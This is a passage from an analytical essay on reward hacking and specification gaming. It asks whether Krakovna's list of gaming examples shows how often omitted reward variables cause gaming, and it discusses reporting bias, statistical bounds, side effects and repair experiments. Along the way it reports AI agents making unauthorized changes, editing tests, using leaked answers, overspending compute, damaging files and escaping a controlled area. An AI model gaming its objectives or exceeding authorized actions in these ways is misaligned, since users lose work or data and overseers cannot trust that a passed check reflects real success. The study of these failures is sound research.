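Krakovna's list includes only behaviour that somebody noticed, found striking and reported, and nobody recorded how many systems people trained without incident. Coding the 62 entries therefore gives each cause's share of the reported cases, which may be very different from its share of all gaming.

### How a case reaches the list

Most odd behaviour is never written up for outsiders to read. Lehman and colleagues explain that researchers often see it as a frustrating distraction, so they fix the bug or refocus the experiment, and the episode survives mostly as a funny story told at conferences. Lehman and colleagues filled their own collection with what they call the "greatest hits". Krakovna thinks her list caught on partly because it is fun to read. A creature that somersaults across the floor makes a better story than a delivery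 robot that scuffs the skirting boards, even if scuffed skirting boards are a more common result of an incomplete objective.

A list also doesn't show how often each behavior occurred. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition to build agents for NetHack, a dungeon game. Many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points. The April 2024 copy of Krakovna's list has no entry for this, but if it did, all those agents would probably count as one case, the same as a glitch that happened once.

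People who study AI accidents have the same problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, is neither complete nor representative, because such data usually reflect reporting behaviour more than how often things happen. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three factors that a raw count mixes together. For gaming with cause $c$, one can write the expected number of listed cases as

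$$n_c = a_c\, r_c\, \ell_c,$$

where $a_c$ is again the number of attempts at tasks with that flaw, $r_c$ the rate at which the system exploits it, and $\ell_c$ the chance that an exploit reaches the list. A list gives only $n_c$, so a cause can look ten times as common as another just because people are ten times as likely to report it.

### A misleading interval

The 62 entries are not a random sample of all gaming, so a confidence interval calculated from them would not reliably show what share of gaming omitted variables cause. If they were a random sample, the four omitted variables found in the first pass would give a 95% Wilson interval of about 2.5% to 15%, and the revised count of six would give one of 4.5% to 19.5%.

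These intervals show how much random sampling could have shifted the share, but the entries weren't sampled at random. If the list had ten times as many entries, collected in the same way, with 40 omissions among 620, the interval would narrow to about 4.8% to 8.7%, but the bias in what people report would be just as large. The intervals also don't account for errors in coding the entries by cause.

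*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests a different approach for incident databases, using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski. For the present question, the idea is to assume nothing about the cases that are missing. If a fraction $\rho$ of all gaming cases never reached the list, and omissions make up a share $q$ of those that did, the true share lies between

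$$(1-\rho)\,q \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\rho)\,q + \rho.$$

With $q = 6/62$, the share in general could be anywhere from 5% to 55% if half the cases are missing, and from 1% to 91% if nine in ten are. The missing fraction is probably even higher, so without further assumptions the list puts almost no limit on that share.

### Side effects have a separate name

A preference for good stories might affect all the causes equally, but Krakovna's rule of including clear hacks and leaving out solutions that are only suboptimal or surprising probably doesn't. An omitted variable can easily produce a system that does its task a little worse than it should, which the rule would exclude. For example, the list includes Ha's giant that fell over but not the figures with very thin legs, which still walked.

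When a system completes its task but damages something else, researchers usually call the damage a side effect. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, which knocks over a vase of water on the way. The objective covers only the box, so knocking over the vase doesn't lower the reward. The paper lists reward hacking as a separate problem, in which an easy solution maximizes the objective but violates the designer's intent. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes instead of cleaning.

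The vase example clearly passes the strict test because the robot really does move the box, the reward has no term for the vase, the robot breaks the vase, and a penalty for breaking it would make the robot go around. Amodei and colleagues expect a system to cause major disruption if doing so brings "even a tiny advantage", and the loss in Theorem 1 arises in the same way.

Amodei and colleagues then describe six sources of reward hacking. Four are mostly measurement flaws: goals the system can only partly observe, abstract concepts a network has to learn, measures that stop tracking success once a system optimizes them, and feedback loops that distort a measure. Another is that exploitable bugs become more likely as systems become more complicated, and the last is tampering with the equipment that computes the reward. None of the six is an omitted variable, because the paper had already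 covered omitted variables under side effects.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell repeat the distinction, describing side effects as cases where designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter, and reward hacking as the exploitation of loopholes. By that division, their model mainly covers side effects, and they say their results help justify methods that limit a system's impact on its surroundings.

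So the list may exclude the failures that the omitted-variable account explains best. It does include two arguable side effects, the sorting program and the line-following robot, but both failed conspicuously at their task. People probably wouldn't have submitted a sorting program that returned a correct list but filled up the disk.

#### How often do side effects occur?

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language models make unauthorized changes while doing ordinary office work. Eleven models each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program then checked every change they made against the changes the user had authorized. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a single meeting in a series, and the agent cancelled both that meeting and the whole series.

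Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% also contained an unauthorized change. This figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the goal automatically counted as met and any change made before asking for clarification counted as a violation. The more relevant figure here is 4.1%, for the 156 unambiguous tasks. A test that checked only whether the task was finished would have passed all of these runs.

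However, not every side effect supports the omitted-variable account. Some agents answered a customer's email and also commented on a linked internal ticket. The comment doesn't help with the email, so there is no trade-off like the one that makes the robot knock over the vase. The agent probably misjudged what the user wanted. The study also records whether a change was authorized, but not how much harm it did.

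### Simulators have more bugs and fewer vases

Most of the listed cases take place in simple settings, which is another reason to think that the list understates omissions. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be much more likely in complex environments. A simulated walker on an empty course has far less to damage than an agent with access to a company's computers.

But the list's high share of environment bugs may not carry over to deployed systems either. A delivery robot, for example, can't gain energy by sinking into the floor. If physics bugs disappeared and nothing replaced them, every other cause would have a larger share.

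Deployed systems have other weaknesses, though. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* classifies technical failures. Among the labels that annotators consider almost certain, the most frequent is generalization failure, with 68 incidents, followed by unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39) and the hazard of generating misinformation (36). Few of these incidents are likely to be gaming, so one can't convert the labels into shares of the four causes. But they suggest that omitted variables would not be the obvious main source of failure even without simulator bugs. Language-model agents can also game tasks in ways that a simulated walker can't, such as by editing tests or using leaked answers.

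### What a defender of the account can claim

A share of about 10% on this list doesn't refute the omitted-variable account as a claim about AI failures in general. The inclusion rule and the simple environments both bias the count against omissions. Adding 50 side effects, all caused by omitted variables, would raise the strict share from 6 of 62 to 56 of 112, or half. Fifty is a small number compared with all the systems people have trained.

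But she can't claim that adding those 50 cases would be fair, because anyone could also add 50 cases of leaked answers or 50 of deceived judges. Missing evidence makes the true share uncertain, but it doesn't show that the share is high.

She also has to decide what the account should explain. If it explains specification gaming in the usual sense, most side effects are outside its subject, so she can't defend it by pointing out that the list omits them. If it explains the harm done by incomplete objectives, omitted variables cause nearly all of that harm by definition. The interesting question is then how much of all the trouble with AI systems comes from incomplete objectives, which a list of clever hacks wasn't compiled to answer.

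The list supports some conclusions regardless of how people chose the entries. A single well-documented case, such as the aircraft simulator, refutes the claim that gaming always comes from an omitted variable. The count also matters to anyone who uses these famous examples to illustrate Russell's point, because most of them illustrate something else. Krakovna uses the list to show that closing one loophole at a time doesn't scale. For that argument, the cases have to be real and varied but not necessarily representative.

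### Evidence that would do better

#### Complete logs

A log of every run in a training programme would include dull cases of gaming and runs without any. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends saving the text of each answer, the total reward, the contribution of each reward term, and the version of the reward code. A developer can then see which term a model exploited.

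An omitted variable has no term in the reward, so it would not appear in those columns. The guide also advises tracking quantities that the reward should not affect, such as answer length. This would catch some omissions, but only those involving a quantity somebody thought to track.

No developer seems to have published a complete log of this kind. *SimHack* plans to release step-by-step records of its training runs, but the researchers planted the loopholes themselves. *BenchShield* (2026) comes closer in its method, separating out the individual exploits in 456 agent runs and recording the main technique used in each exploit. Reward hacking occurred in 314 of the runs (69%), with 419 exploits in total. The original records almost never showed whether an attempted exploit had affected the reward, so a useful log has to record how the score was computed as well as what the agent did.

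Developers presumably have better records than outsiders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that nobody outside a company can analyse its internal incident reports.

#### Incident databases that include side effects

Some recent collections do include side effects. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) covers incidents with coding agents, 48 of which caused financial loss, mainly because agents reserved more computing resources than they needed. Cost is a good candidate for an omitted variable, since any user could have specified it and the agents' work passed checks that didn't measure it. But the study sorts these incidents by type of damage, and its largest categories, system degradation and data loss, could each result from an omission, a bug or a misunderstood request.

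*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that 42% of reports of agents damaging or leaking files involve harm outside the project the agent was working on. Among the reports that show when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed immediately in 83% and only later in 10%. Harm that users never noticed would be missing from these reports. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) raises the related concern that when a coding agent finishes a task but also causes harm, the apparent success may reassure the user.

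Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic events and under-represent chronic and diffuse harm. A gradual decline in community well-being, one of the omitted variables in the recommendation example, could easily be missing from such a database.

Even a complete database would need reliable information about causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, say that outsiders seldom know exactly why an incident happened. They assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each of the first 41 incidents they labelled, and marked about half of all their labels as only "potential". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that nobody has applied any of the AI Incident Database's classifications to the whole database.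 They also find no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses, which would include most gaming caught during training.

#### Adding the missing term

Researchers can test an individual case by adding the supposedly missing term, retraining the system and checking whether the gaming stops. Ha's bonus for smaller legs is an early example of adding a term.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* reports a more direct test. A simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and it earns reward when a sensor detects less dirt. Trained on this reward alone, the robot covered two of the four patches and took none to the bin. The researcher then added a penalty for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. After retraining, the robot covered no patches and took two to the bin.

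Adding a term stopped the covering, but the original fault was a measurement flaw, because the sensor counted covered dirt as clean. An added term can therefore stop gaming that wasn't caused by an omitted variable, so the strict test also requires that the rewarded quantity actually rise.

The experiment has other weaknesses. The retrained robot also learned from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, its performance fell back towards the original level after the demonstrations were overwritten in its memory, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. The paper's figures also imply that the retrained robot picked up one patch of dirt and never delivered it, although the paper describes this behaviour as eliminated.

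Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, learn the extra term automatically. Their method learns a correction from preferences between what a system does under the proxy reward and what a safer reference system does. On the flawed rewards that Pan and colleagues built, it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch. This result isn't evidence that omitted variables are the cause, because a learned correction can repair a bad measure just as well as an omission.

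In a more informative experiment, researchers would name the variable they suspect is missing before anyone had found a fix. They would then train separate copies of the system, each with one repair: an added term for that variable, a better measure, a corrected environment or a protected scorer. For OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, they would have separately tested the walls and the penalty for leaving the field.

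Researchers would need to retrain a fair number of systems. If none of ten retrained systems games the reward, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. If none of 30 does, the limit falls to about 10%. The researchers would also have to watch for new exploits. Dharna and colleagues report that the StarCraft agents found their way out of the controlled area only after researchers had patched the shield exploit.
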